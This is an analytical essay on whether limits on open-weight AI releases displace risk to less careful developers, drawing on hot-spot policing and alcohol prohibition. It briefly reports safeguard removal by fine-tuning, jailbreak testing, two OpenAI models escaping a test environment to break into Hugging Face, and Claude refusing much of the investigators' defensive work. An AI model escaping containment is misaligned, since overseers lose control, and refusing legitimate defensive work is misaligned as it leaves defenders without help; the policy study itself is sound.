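# Does restricting open model weights push risky AI development to less careful developers?

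## The displacement argument and how to test it

The displacement argument is an objection to laws that would limit the release of open-weight AI models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. People who make it usually grant that some releases are dangerous, but they worry that a limit binds only the developers who obey it. Users who wanted an open model will get one from somebody else, and if that supplier does less testing and has weaker safeguards, the public may end up worse off. "Displacement" here means that a restriction stops an activity in one place or form and causes it to reappear in another.

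Critics of policing, temperance campaigns and drug enforcement have all argued that restricting an activity pushes it elsewhere, and in some of those cases researchers have measured how much moved. In AI, people have made this argument far more often than they have tested it. Judging it means asking how much activity would move, how dangerous it would be in its new location, and whether total harm would still fall.

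### Open weights and marginal risk

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that turn a user's input into an output. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a range of options for sharing a model. A company can keep it private, let people use it through a chatbot, or sell access through an API, which lets other software send requests to the company's servers. In an open-weight release, users get the weights themselves. Most such releases are not open source in the usual sense, because the developer withholds the training code and data.

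Releasing a model's weights is irreversible. A company that hosts its own model can watch how customers use it, fix a flaw for everybody at once, or switch the model off. It can't do any of this with copies on other people's machines. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down, and Bengio and colleagues count that as a significant barrier to casual misuse, but a determined person can still find a copy that someone stored or reposted. Anyone who has the weights can also remove safeguards. A model refuses harmful requests largely because its developer trained it to, and further training can stop the refusals.

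The marginal risk of a release is the risk it adds beyond that already posed by existing models and other technologies. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, describes a researcher at the nonprofit CivAI who asked a Chinese open model with its guardrails removed how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and the model answered. The anecdote shows that the safeguards were gone, but judging the marginal risk would require knowing how much the answer added to what a textbook or an older model would have supplied.

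The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that leading open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capability, a figure cited in Hedlin (2026), *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*. If that lag holds, an American company that published its best model would make that capability openly available some months sooner than it otherwise would have been. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases in risk compound, even though any single release can look minor. Ten successive releases that each raised total risk by 5 percent would together raise it by 63 percent.

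### What a government can restrict

"Restricting open models" can mean several different policies, which bind different people and would push activity in different directions.

A release limit binds a country's own developers by forbidding publication or making it conditional on safety tests. The displacement argument mainly concerns such limits. The United States debated them in 2026 without enacting a general one. In September three senators, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, were negotiating a bill that would require developers to design against catastrophic risks and let the government block the release of certain advanced models it judged unsafe (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relaying a Reuters report). The Trump administration also set up a voluntary safety review. MacCarthy understands it to exclude open weights, but the administration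 had not published the framework by mid-October, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI…*, lists its coverage among the unknowns. The Commerce Department did act against two closed models. On June 12 it told Anthropic that exporting Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person required a licence, and the company disabled both worldwide because it could not check each user's nationality (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

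Limits on the use of foreign models bind customers and the firms that host models for them. These limits came under active debate on July 27, when the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, a model within one generation of the American frontier. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, writes that the administration was reportedly considering trade restrictions on Moonshot through the Entity List, a national-security blacklist, and an order making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* describes other ideas under discussion, including emergency economic powers, disclosure rules and warning letters. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, noted that by mid-October Washington had put no Chinese open-weight company on the Entity List over distillation,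 the practice of training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Sharma points out that the measures Congress has enacted work through the government's own purchasing, such as a defence bill that ordered the Pentagon to remove the Chinese developer DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days. More recent proposals focus more on competition. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) covers legislation to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, and a November joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) lists "Build the American Alternative" first among its recommendations.

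If a limit on foreign models worked, it would move American users toward American suppliers, which would be good if those suppliers were more careful. Critics of such limits worry that people would evade them. MacCarthy quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng, who predicts that a ban would stop law-abiding American firms from using the models, while "bad actors abroad would simply download them."

Input controls restrict what developers need to build models, such as advanced chips or the American model outputs that some of them use for distillation. The United States has restricted chip exports to China since 2022. A foreign developer short of chips has more trouble filling the gap that an American limit on releasing model weights would leave, so the two policies could work better together than apart.

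### The argument, premise by premise

Stated in full, the case against release limits needs four claims to be true.

1. Activity moves: some of the people whom the limit stops carry on with another supplier or in another country.
2. It moves in quantity, so that the limit stops much less than it appears to.
3. It moves to less careful actors, who test less, guard less or answer to nobody.
4. The harm added in the new place exceeds the harm prevented in the old one.

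Most public versions of the argument focus on where users will go. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter of July 24 whose signatories include Nvidia, Meta, Google and OpenAI, urges policymakers to avoid premature restrictions that "drive innovation overseas". The signatories concede that developers cannot control weights once they are released and that modified versions are hard to trace. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) similarly argues that domestic rules penalising open weights would cede leadership in open models to other countries. Similar lobbying continued into December, when the Business Software Alliance pressed lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

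Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory of Technological Power* (August 2026) makes the argument most bluntly. It claims that shutting down American open-weight development would probably not slow China and "would redirect the global spread of open AI toward Chinese models." The mechanism is plausible because most governments, universities and startups will never train a frontier model, and many cannot afford to depend on proprietary ones, so they will build on whatever is open. Chinese models already accounted for 41 percent of downloads on Hugging Face over the preceding year.

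All of this concerns market share. A university that builds a language tutor on Alibaba's Qwen because no comparable American model is available has switched supplier, which may matter a good deal for American influence but makes nobody less safe unless Qwen is the more dangerous model in that use. The argument that lost customers lead to added harm also needs the claim that the developers who gain them are less careful, and fewer writers make that claim. Hedlin does treat safety as the issue, arguing that the United States should build safer open models or leave the world's open ecosystem to China. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, published in October 2026, cites testing that found Chinese models far easier to jailbreak than American ones. It recommends a regular schedule of American open releases, each after the model has passed an independent risk evaluation.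 That requirement is itself a mild limit on release, which suggests that the two camps disagree less than their slogans imply.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) gives the fullest version of the argument. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, starts from the fact that most countries cannot train frontier models. Only 30 countries have public cloud facilities offering the specialised chips that AI runs on. For the rest, downloading somebody else's weights is one of the few ways to have AI under their own control. If governments restrict this without providing an alternative, Gomes expects more unauthorised use through informal channels ("Shadow AI"), deeper dependence on foreign cloud companies, and a shift in demand to providers outside Western regulation. Activity would then move from settings that auditors can partly see to settings with minimal oversight.

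Gomes also thinks release limits miss the real weakness. In a 2024 experiment that the paper cites, Qi and colleagues undid a model's safety training by retraining it on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's own paid service, for under $0.20. Closed models that customers can retrain are therefore vulnerable too. But a company that sells retraining can screen the examples and close the account, while the publisher of a downloaded file can do neither. Gomes would prefer to build verification into the chips themselves. Gomes thinks a halfway policy, combining restriction with monitored cloud services and subsidised access, would keep a larger share of activity where auditors can reach it, though people set on evading oversight would still leave.

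The paper's claim is narrower than the one in its subtitle, that restriction "may undermine the safety it seeks to protect". Gomes accepts that access limits can reduce real risks, especially for extreme capabilities, and argues only that displacement may offset the gain where no governed alternative exists. Whether it does depends on the size of the displacement, which the existing evidence does not establish.

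Gomes offers two main pieces of evidence for displacement. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. In a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the research firm Gartner, 69 percent said their organisations suspected, or had evidence, that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. Both findings show evasion, but neither gives a displacement rate, because that requires knowing how much activity the restrictions blocked. The $160 million of smuggled chips would equal 80 percent of the purchases blocked by export controls if those totalled $200 million, but only 1 percent if they totalled $16 billion. The Gartner figure counts organisations with any suspected breach, so a firm where one employee in a thousand ignored the ban counts the same as a firm where everyone did. Neither case involves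 a limit on open releases. Gomes also cites the growth of Hugging Face to more than two million public models by 2025, but developers were free to publish during that period, so a release limit can't have caused the growth.

### The case for release limits

Supporters of limits point out that a regulator can later allow the release of a safe model it wrongly held back, but a developer cannot undo the release of a dangerous one. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) propose tiers of release in which a model becomes more open as its developer demonstrates that it is safe. They acknowledge the displacement problem, writing that one company can publish, with minimal evaluation, a model that another considers too dangerous to open. They conclude that developers need common standards, while others cite the same problem as a reason to have no limits.

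MacCarthy calls a ban on open models as a class "a terrible idea" and wants open and closed models to face the same tests, and those that fail to be banned. MacCarthy answers the prediction that bad actors will download banned models anyway by comparing it to what opponents of gun control say about outlaws and guns, and notes that governments have still banned guns, to the benefit of public safety. A more concrete reply is that people generally get weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or run models on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which are subject to American law. A failed model would survive on the dark web, but ordinary firms don't get their software there.

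In effect, MacCarthy claims that some activity would move but most would not. That may be right, but MacCarthy gives no more measurement than Gomes does, and the gun comparison is only as strong as the studies of gun laws behind it. MacCarthy also concedes that hosts and customers beyond the reach of American law are the hard part, and proposes dealing with them through cooperation with China, with access to the American market as leverage. *Regulate, Don't Ban* proposes the same condition of entry for every model, Chinese or American, and notes that Beijing already screens models before public release, though for political content.

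### A test for the argument

Two numbers are enough to state the disagreement precisely. The displacement rate, *d*, is the share of the stopped activity that reappears elsewhere, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The danger ratio, *k*, is the harm per unit of displaced activity divided by the harm per unit of the activity it replaced.

Suppose a restriction stops *Q* units of activity, each of which would have caused harm *h*. It prevents harm of *hQ*. Elsewhere *dQ* units reappear, each causing harm of *kh*. The change in total harm is therefore

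*dkhQ* − *hQ* = *hQ*(*dk* − 1),

and total harm falls only if *d* × *k* is below 1.

Because *d* cannot exceed 1, a restriction can raise total harm only if the displaced activity is more dangerous than what it replaced. Even then, total harm can fall. If half the activity moves to less careful actors and becomes 50 percent more harmful, *dk* is 0.75 and total harm falls by a quarter.

Economists can estimate *d* from elasticities when nobody has observed it directly. An elasticity is the percentage change in the quantity demanded or supplied when the price changes by one percent. Open model weights are often free, so "price" has to include everything else the user gives up: computing costs, engineers' time, legal risk, and the inconvenience of settling for a second choice.

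Say a restriction withdraws supply equal to a small share *r* of the market, and the price rises by *p* percent as a result. Suppliers whom the restriction does not touch hold a share *s* of the market and have a supply elasticity *e*, so their extra output adds *e* × *s* × *p* to the market. Users, with a demand elasticity *D* (a negative number, since people use less when the price rises), cut back by |*D*| × *p*. Together the two responses must account for the whole withdrawal:

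*r* = *esp* + |*D*|*p*.

The displacement rate is the part that other suppliers fill. Dividing *esp* by the total, the price change cancels out:

*d* = *es* / (*es* + |*D*|).

If *e* = 2, *s* = 0.5 and *D* = −0.5, and the restriction withdraws 10 percent of the market, the price rises by about 6.7 percent. Unrestricted suppliers, who hold half the market, expand by 13.3 percent, which is 6.7 percent of the whole market. Users give up the remaining 3.3 percent. So *d* is 0.67, and the restriction fails once *k* exceeds 1.5.

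Those values are only illustrative, and the answer is sensitive to them:

| Supply elasticity *e* | Unrestricted share *s* | Demand elasticity *D* | Displacement rate *d* | Restriction fails once *k* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.67 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.1 | −0.5 | 0.29 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 0.9 | −0.5 | 0.78 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.33 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −2 | 0.33 | 3.0 |

A restriction that covers nine-tenths of the market can still reduce risk if displaced activity is three times as dangerous as the original, while one that covers a tenth can increase risk if displaced activity is even slightly more dangerous. The figure of 41 percent of Hugging Face downloads is best used as a rough value of *s* for a limit on American releases. It is probably too low, since developers in France and elsewhere publish open models too. It doesn't estimate *d*, because Chinese models reached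 that share while American companies were free to release whatever they liked. Both the share and the elasticity will also change over time. Sharma reported in September that Beijing was considering export controls on its own labs' most advanced weights, which would leave fewer suppliers to replace restricted American models.

The formula describes ordinary goods, for which each extra unit costs something to make. Weights will need a different treatment because anyone can copy them for almost nothing. The formula also treats all users as alike, which could be badly misleading for AI. If a limit stops 100 users, of whom 90 give up and 10 determined ones find another source, the displacement rate is only 0.1. But if those 10 were responsible for 90 percent of the harm, each is nine times as harmful as the average user the limit stopped. Then *k* is 9 even if the new supplier is as careful as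 the old one, and total harm falls by only a tenth.

The test has to count net harm, because open models also prevent some harm. In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Brookings reports that when Hugging Face's staff tried to investigate, Claude refused much of the work, so they turned to a version of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model. A restriction that took such tools from defenders would prevent less harm than it seemed to. The test also leaves out benefits unrelated to safety, such as cheap access for poorer countries, so a restriction could pass it and still do more harm than good overall.

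To measure *d* directly, researchers have to compare what happened with what would have happened without the restriction. They look for a natural experiment, an event that restricts some people or places and not others, and compare the two groups. They also have to check everywhere the activity might have moved, because any displacement they don't look for will be counted as zero. Sometimes they find that harm also decreases outside the restricted area, which criminologists call a diffusion of benefits. In that case *d* is negative, a result the elasticity formula can never give.

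## Policing crime hot spots

Criminologists have tested for displacement more often than researchers in any other field, mostly around crime hot spots. *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* (Braga, Turchan and colleagues, 2019) reports that small places such as street corners, shops and single blocks generate about half of all crime. Hot-spot policing concentrates patrols, arrests and other police efforts on those places. Since at least the 1970s, critics have objected that offenders will just move somewhere nearby.

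### How researchers measure displacement

An evaluator counts crimes before and after a police operation in three kinds of area. The treated area gets the extra policing. The catchment area, usually a ring of streets around the treated area, gets no extra policing and is where offenders would most likely go. The control area is a similar place that the operation should not affect, so its crime count indicates what would have happened without it. The evaluator compares the treated area with the control area to see whether the policing worked, and the catchment area with the control area to see whether crime moved.

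Reviewers usually express each comparison as an odds ratio. If the treated area had *T*₀ crimes before and *T*₁ after, and the control area had *C*₀ and *C*₁, the ratio is

(*T*₀ × *C*₁) / (*T*₁ × *C*₀).

A ratio above 1 means crime fell relative to the control area. The same calculation for the catchment area gives a ratio below 1 if crime moved there and above 1 if the benefits spread.

Suppose crime in the control area falls from 200 to 180, a drop of 10 percent. Crime in the treated area falls from 200 to 150 instead of the expected 180, so the police prevented 30 crimes. Crime in the catchment area falls from 300 to 279 instead of the expected 270. Those 9 extra crimes give a displacement rate *d* of 9/30, or 0.3. An evaluator with no control area would have seen crime fall in the catchment area and reported a diffusion of benefits.

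### The Jersey City experiment

Most evaluators look for displacement only after they have established that a policing project worked. David Weisburd and colleagues designed an experiment in Jersey City, New Jersey, specifically to detect it. *Does crime just move around the corner* (2006) reports the experiment, and *The Police Foundation Displacement and Diffusion Study* (Weisburd, Wyckoff and colleagues, 2010) gives a shorter account.

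The researchers chose sites where any displacement should be detectable. Offenders made money from the crimes, so they had a reason to continue, and no physical barriers kept them from moving to nearby streets. Those streets had enough crime for a fall to be visible, but not so much that it would hide crime displaced from the sites.

Cornelison Avenue was a centre of street prostitution. The police assigned two full-time officers there, arrested clients in seven undercover operations, fenced off a wooded area and worked with groups that offered drug treatment and social services. Storms Avenue was a violent drug market. A nine-officer narcotics squad took over the area, which two officers had previously covered, and prosecutors fast-tracked cases against 21 repeat violent offenders. The researchers dropped a third site, chosen for its burglaries, because the police did not carry out the plan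 there consistently.

The researchers drew two catchment areas around each site, one on the adjoining blocks and one further out, and the police kept extra officers out of both. Twelve trained observers made more than 6,000 observations before, during and after the operation, each covering one block for 20 minutes.

In the first month, observed prostitution at Cornelison Avenue fell by almost 70 percent, from three events per observation to one. It also fell in the surrounding catchment areas, by 38 to 64 percent after adjustment for citywide trends. Drug activity at Storms Avenue fell by 55 percent in the first month. The streets around it already had little drug activity, and the declines there were large in percentage terms but not statistically significant. Disorder such as public drinking and loud disputes fell significantly both at Storms Avenue and around it.

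For streets that got no extra policing, these falls are large enough to raise a doubt. The experiment had no separate control areas, and the researchers used citywide calls to the police instead. If something else was reducing street crime in those neighbourhoods, it would have looked like a diffusion of benefits. The timing counts against that explanation at Cornelison Avenue, where prostitution in both catchment areas fell by more than half in the month the police arrived.

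Interviews with people arrested at the two sites also suggest that few offenders moved. Three prostitutes (9.7 percent) and six people from the drug site (11.8 percent) said they had moved their business elsewhere. Those figures probably understate movement, because someone who had left for good was less likely to be arrested there.

Changes of method were more common. Some women began arranging meetings with clients in advance to stay off the street, where the observers would have counted them. Weisburd and colleagues argue that the public still gained because street disorder fell. In terms of the test above, they claim that the danger ratio *k* was below 1. That is plausible for the neighbours, but the women may well have been in more danger in a client's room than on the street.

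### The pooled studies

In 2009, Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of crime-prevention projects. Most of the projects changed the surroundings, for example with better locks, cameras or street closures. The evaluators ran more than 570 tests for displacement or diffusion. The breakdown below comes from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement*.

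| What offenders might change | Tests | Displacement observed | Diffusion observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Type of crime | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |
| All | 572 | 26% | 27% |

Diffusion was more common than displacement only for moves from place to place. Displacement was more common for every other kind of change, though the evidence there is much thinner. The overall totals are about equal, and people who cite the review usually describe only that result. Swapping a restricted AI model for another is closer to changing target or method than to changing streets, so the lower rows are more relevant.

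These percentages describe how often displacement appeared, not how much crime moved. They are also generous estimates of both displacement and diffusion. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* explains that the reviewers counted any evidence "consistent with" either. Only 13 of the studies had enough data to compare amounts. In those, when crime moved, the increase tended to be smaller than the reduction the project achieved, so *d* was usually below 1.

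Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011) did a similar review for policing in *Spatial displacement and diffusion of benefits among geographically focused policing initiatives*. They found 44 eligible studies, 25 of which had no control area, and pooled the 16 with usable counts for all three kinds of area. They ran the analysis once with the figures most favourable to the police and once with the least favourable, because some studies allowed more than one calculation.

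| | Treated areas: odds ratio | Crime compared with expectation | Catchment areas: odds ratio | Crime compared with expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best case | 1.39 | 28% lower | 1.14 | 12% lower |
| Worst case | 1.15 | 13% lower | 1.04 | 4% lower (not significant) |

Neither case shows displacement on average, and the central estimates point to diffusion, but a result that is not statistically significant can still allow for substantial displacement. The confidence interval for the worst case's catchment ratio runs from 0.95 to 1.13, and a ratio of 0.95 would mean about 5 percent more crime than expected. That would make *d* about 0.4 if the catchment areas started with as much crime as the treated areas, or 0.8 if they started with twice as much.

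The best evidence for diffusion comes from the five randomised trials in the set, whose pooled ratios were 1.34 for treated areas and 1.15 for catchment areas, both statistically significant. The type of policing may also matter. Where departments mainly added officers, the catchment ratio was 1.00, meaning no change nearby. It was 1.07 for community policing and problem-oriented policing, in which officers try to fix whatever draws crime to a place, though chance could explain the difference. The individual studies are less encouraging than the pooled ratios, since the original evaluators reported at least some displacement in 39 percent of the 44.

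Braga and colleagues' later review covered 65 studies of hot-spot policing with 78 tests, 62 of which found noteworthy reductions in crime. It too found that benefits were more likely than crime to spread to nearby streets. They mention several newer studies that fit this pattern less well, including one by Blattman and colleagues that found modest displacement.

This evidence concerns small places, and a crackdown on a whole district might work differently. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* (Telep and colleagues, 2014) covers 43 studies of medium-sized and large areas, none of them randomised, and pools 20 of them. Crime fell significantly in the treated areas, with no significant displacement or diffusion overall. In Britain's New Deal for Communities, a regeneration programme for poor neighbourhoods, evaluators checked 383 surrounding zones and found displacement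 from place to place in 2 percent, diffusion in 23 percent and neither in the other 75 percent.

Drug dealing should be a harder case, because customers still want the drug after police clear a corner. *Street-level drug law enforcement* (Mazerolle, Eggins and Higginson, 2020), an Australian review, pooled 18 studies and found a ratio of 1.29 for drug crime in treated areas, where a ratio above 1 means less crime. That ratio doesn't measure spillover directly, but the review also compared results by size of area. If dealers only moved a block or two, drug crime would fall in operations on single corners but not in those covering whole neighbourhoods, where the dealers would still be inside the area measured. The review found the reverse. The ratio was 1.43 for neighbourhoods and larger areas, equivalent to 30 percent less drug crime, and 0.96 for small places, which is no significant change.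 This evidence is indirect, since the larger programmes often involved other agencies and community groups as well. The review also relies on official records such as arrests, and police who patrol a corner more heavily will make more arrests there.

### Why offenders often stay put

The hot-spot results make more sense if offenders weigh effort and risk against reward than if they are bent on committing a fixed number of crimes, because moving elsewhere has several drawbacks for them.

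Good opportunities for crime exist only in certain places. A drug dealer needs a corner with passing customers, places to hide the stock and neighbours who don't interfere. The next corner may have none of these, and other dealers may already hold the corners that do. One man arrested at Storms Avenue said of dealing away from home, "it ain't your turf. That's how people get themselves killed."

An offender's knowledge of a place is also less useful elsewhere. Most of the people in the Jersey City study lived near where they worked, and they knew the regular customers, the escape routes and who to ask for help. Offenders are less likely to go to a place the further it is from their usual haunts, a pattern criminologists call "familiarity decay".

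Some people quit an activity when it gets harder because they were never very committed to it. When police and street closures disrupted a prostitution market in London, researchers found that many of the women had taken up the work as an easy way to make money and quit when it stopped being easy.

One reason crime can fall in neighbouring streets is that offenders don't know where an operation ends. In Jersey City, they could see that there were many police around but didn't know the boundaries of the target area, so they had reason to be careful on the next block too. A simpler explanation is that the police had jailed people who used to offend both inside and outside the target area. Bowers and colleagues could not rule this out, but they consider it unlikely to be the full explanation, because benefits also spread from projects that relied on locks and cameras, which lead to few people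 being jailed.

### What the studies could miss

Counting crime in a catchment area can detect only short-distance displacement. Suppose a crackdown displaces 100 robberies. If they all move to surrounding streets that normally have 400, the count there rises by a quarter and the evaluator will notice. If they scatter across a city with 10,000 robberies a year, the total rises by 1 percent, which ordinary variation would hide. A move to another city or country, which drug-policy writers call the "balloon effect", would not appear in the data. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing acknowledges that the published figures may undercount displacement for this reason, and because offenders may switch to crimes that are harder to detect, such as internet fraud.

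If offenders prefer places they know (familiarity decay), then finding few displaced offenders in nearby areas makes it less likely that many moved further away. This reasoning depends on physical distance, so it applies to someone who walks to a street corner but not to online activity, where a new supplier is as easy to reach as the old one.

Averaging across offenders may also be misleading. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing expects casual offenders to be less likely to carry on elsewhere than career criminals, people funding an addiction and people who offend for profit. If the six people who moved from the drug site were its busiest dealers, the share of dealing that moved was much larger than the 11.8 percent figure.

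A company or government that wants an open-weight model resembles the committed offender more than the casual one, at least in its ability to find a substitute. It has staff to compare suppliers and money to switch. It doesn't have to move onto a rival's turf, and much of what its engineers know about running one model applies to the next. The reasons people stayed on Cornelison Avenue and Storms Avenue are therefore weak or absent, so the low displacement rates measured there are a poor guide to *d* for a limit on model releases. They do show that blocked activity doesn't always reappear in full somewhere else.

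## Banning alcohol: the United States in 1920 and South Africa in 2020

An alcohol ban is a closer comparison than hot-spot policing for a limit on open-weight models, because a drinker whose usual bar closes only has to find another seller, not move to an unfamiliar street corner. The United States banned the alcohol trade for almost 14 years, long enough for new suppliers to build a business. South Africa's best-studied ban lasted five weeks.

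### What Prohibition banned and who took over the supply

The Eighteenth Amendment to the US Constitution took effect on January 17, 1920. The Volstead Act, which enforced it, covered any drink containing 0.5 percent alcohol or more, including beer and wine. The Act outlawed making, transporting, selling, importing and exporting alcohol, but not buying or drinking it (Kyvig, 1979, *Repealing National Prohibition*). People could keep whatever they already had at home. Doctors could prescribe spirits, churches could use wine, and factories could buy industrial alcohol that the producer had made undrinkable. Cider and fruit juice were illegal only if a jury found them intoxicating in fact.

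The legal alcohol trade collapsed under Prohibition. The historian Jack Blocker reports in *Did Prohibition Really Work?* (2006) that 1,300 American breweries made full-strength beer in 1916 and none did a decade later. The number of wineries fell from 318 to 27, and most surviving distilleries produced little but industrial alcohol.

Some of the replacement supply came through the exemptions. Within six months, more than 15,000 doctors and 57,000 pharmacists had obtained licences to dispense liquor. Grape growers used supposed warning labels to tell customers that their juice would turn into wine if left for sixty days, and California's grape output quadrupled over the decade.

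The rest was illegal. Thieves took perhaps 20 million gallons of old stock from government-bonded warehouses. British liquor exports to the Bahamas, a staging post for smugglers, rose from 944 gallons in 1918 to 386,000 in 1922. By the late 1920s, about a million gallons a year were arriving from Canada. Bootleggers also bought industrial alcohol and tried to distil out the poisons that made it undrinkable. By 1930, according to Kyvig, illegal stills were the main source of liquor.

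### How much people still drank

Nobody kept records of illegal sales, so economists have to infer consumption from its effects. In *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition*, Miron and Zwiebel (1991) used statistics on mortality, mental health and crime, including arrests for drunkenness. They estimated how closely each statistic followed consumption when alcohol was legal and tax records showed how much people drank, then used that relationship to estimate consumption during the ban. For example, if arrests normally fall by 10 percent when drinking falls by 10 percent, and arrests fall by half during a ban, drinking probably fell by half too.

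Miron and Zwiebel estimate that alcohol consumption fell to about 30 percent of its earlier level at the start of Prohibition, then rose to 60 or 70 percent over the next several years. The legal industry had almost disappeared, so nearly everything people still drank came from replacement sources. The displacement rate *d* was therefore about 0.3 at first and 0.6 to 0.7 later. These figures are slightly too high because some of the alcohol was legal medicine or old stock.

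Dills, Jacobson and Miron (2005), in *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption*, studied drunkenness arrests by city, using one set of figures that a pro-Prohibition group collected from up to 301 cities and another that an anti-Prohibition group collected from up to 599. Before 1920, arrests in both sets closely followed national alcohol consumption. The researchers found that Prohibition reduced arrests by roughly 20 to 30 percent in 1920–22 and had no detectable effect in 1923–25.

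The near-zero effect that Dills and colleagues find seems to contradict Miron and Zwiebel, but much of the difference comes from the choice of baseline. From 1923, arrests were still 36 to 52 percent below their pre-1918 average, a fall at least as large as the one Miron and Zwiebel infer for drinking. Dills and colleagues instead compare arrests with the level predicted from each city's own trend, the liquor tax, national income and the number of young people. They have good reason to, since arrests had been falling for years before the ban. But if drinking would have recovered after the First World War without a ban, their method may understate Prohibition's effect. Police may also have changed how readily they arrested drunks, or recorded some of them as Prohibition offenders instead, and Dills and colleagues accept that they can't tell from their data whether this happened.

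Dills and Miron (2003), in *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis*, estimate that national Prohibition reduced deaths from cirrhosis of the liver, another indicator of drinking, by 10 to 20 percent. These deaths fall soon after people stop drinking but can take decades to rise after they start again, so the estimate could miss part of a recovery in drinking during the 1920s.

Kyvig relies on taxed sales after repeal. Americans aged 15 and over drank an average of 2.56 gallons of pure alcohol a year in 1911–15 and 0.97 gallons in 1934. Kyvig reasons that drinking almost certainly didn't fall when it became legal again, so it can't have been much higher during the ban than in 1934. The Great Depression explains some of the drop but probably not most of it, since cigarette consumption fell by only about 15 percent between 1929 and 1933. In 1932, the economist Clark Warburton gave a much smaller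 estimate, that alcohol purchases might have fallen by 20 percent between 1911–14 and 1927–30. *Alcohol Prohibition Was a Failure* (1991), a paper by Mark Thornton for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites Warburton's figures.

The table converts each result into a displacement rate, on the assumption that arrests and deaths move in proportion to drinking.

| Evidence | Period | Reduction | Implied *d* |
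|---|---|---|---|
| Several proxies (Miron and Zwiebel) | First years | 70% | 0.3 |
| Several proxies (Miron and Zwiebel) | Later years | 30–40% | 0.6–0.7 |
| Drunkenness arrests (Dills and colleagues) | 1920–22 | 20–30% | 0.7–0.8 |
| Drunkenness arrests (Dills and colleagues) | 1923–25 | About zero | About 1 |
| Cirrhosis deaths (Dills and Miron) | Prohibition as a whole | 10–20% | 0.8–0.9 |
| Taxed sales after repeal (Kyvig) | 1934 | 62% | 0.4 |
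| Purchases (Warburton) | 1927–30 | 20% | 0.8 |

Estimates of displacement vary widely, but both studies that separate early from later years found that displacement increased between the two periods. Most estimates for later years are also well above those from the policing studies. If *d* was 0.65, Prohibition would have increased total harm as long as illegal alcohol did more than about 1.5 times as much damage per unit as legal alcohol.

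Economists also disagree about the state bans that came before national Prohibition. Dills and Miron found that these had little effect on cirrhosis. Law and Marks (2020), in *Did Early Twentieth-Century Alcohol Prohibition Affect Mortality?*, found that bans introduced between 1900 and 1920 significantly reduced deaths from disease and poor decisions related to alcohol. Their measure covers more than cirrhosis, which responds slowly to changes in drinking, and they dated the bans more carefully. Of 18 state bans, only two took effect in the year they passed, and six took effect two or more calendar years later. Counting from the date of passage treats some wet years as dry, which makes a ban look weaker than it was.

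Law and Marks also adjusted for counties that had gone dry before their states did, but the data behind that adjustment are poor. Jacks, Pendakur and Shigeoka (2020), in *Urban Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition*, closely examined a few states in the same dataset and found that about 75 percent of the entries were wrong. Even if Law and Marks are right, their result mainly concerns the first years of state bans, so the national ban could still have lost much of its effect as bootleggers became established.

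### Whether illegal drink was more dangerous

Thornton argues that Prohibition made alcohol more harmful. He explains this with the "iron law of prohibition", a phrase he credits to Richard Cowan. According to this law, the more intensely authorities enforce a ban, the more potent the banned substance becomes. Writers on drug policy also apply the idea to later changes, such as the move from prescription pills to heroin.

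An illegal seller's largest cost is avoiding detection, which is harder with a bulky product. Suppose a smuggler spends $1 to hide and move each gallon of drink. Beer is about 5 percent alcohol, so concealment adds $20 to the cost of each gallon of pure alcohol sold as beer, but only $2.22 if it is sold as spirits at 45 percent. This makes spirits cheaper relative to beer, so drinkers switch to spirits.

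Prices partly support this. Thornton cites figures from Irving Fisher, a Yale economist who supported Prohibition, in which the price of beer rose more than 700 percent and that of spirits 270 percent. But Kyvig quotes Fisher's prices for 1928 in more detail, and only some of them fit the iron law. Beer had risen 600 percent since 1916 and corn whiskey 150 percent, as the law predicts, but gin had risen 520 percent, nearly as much as beer.

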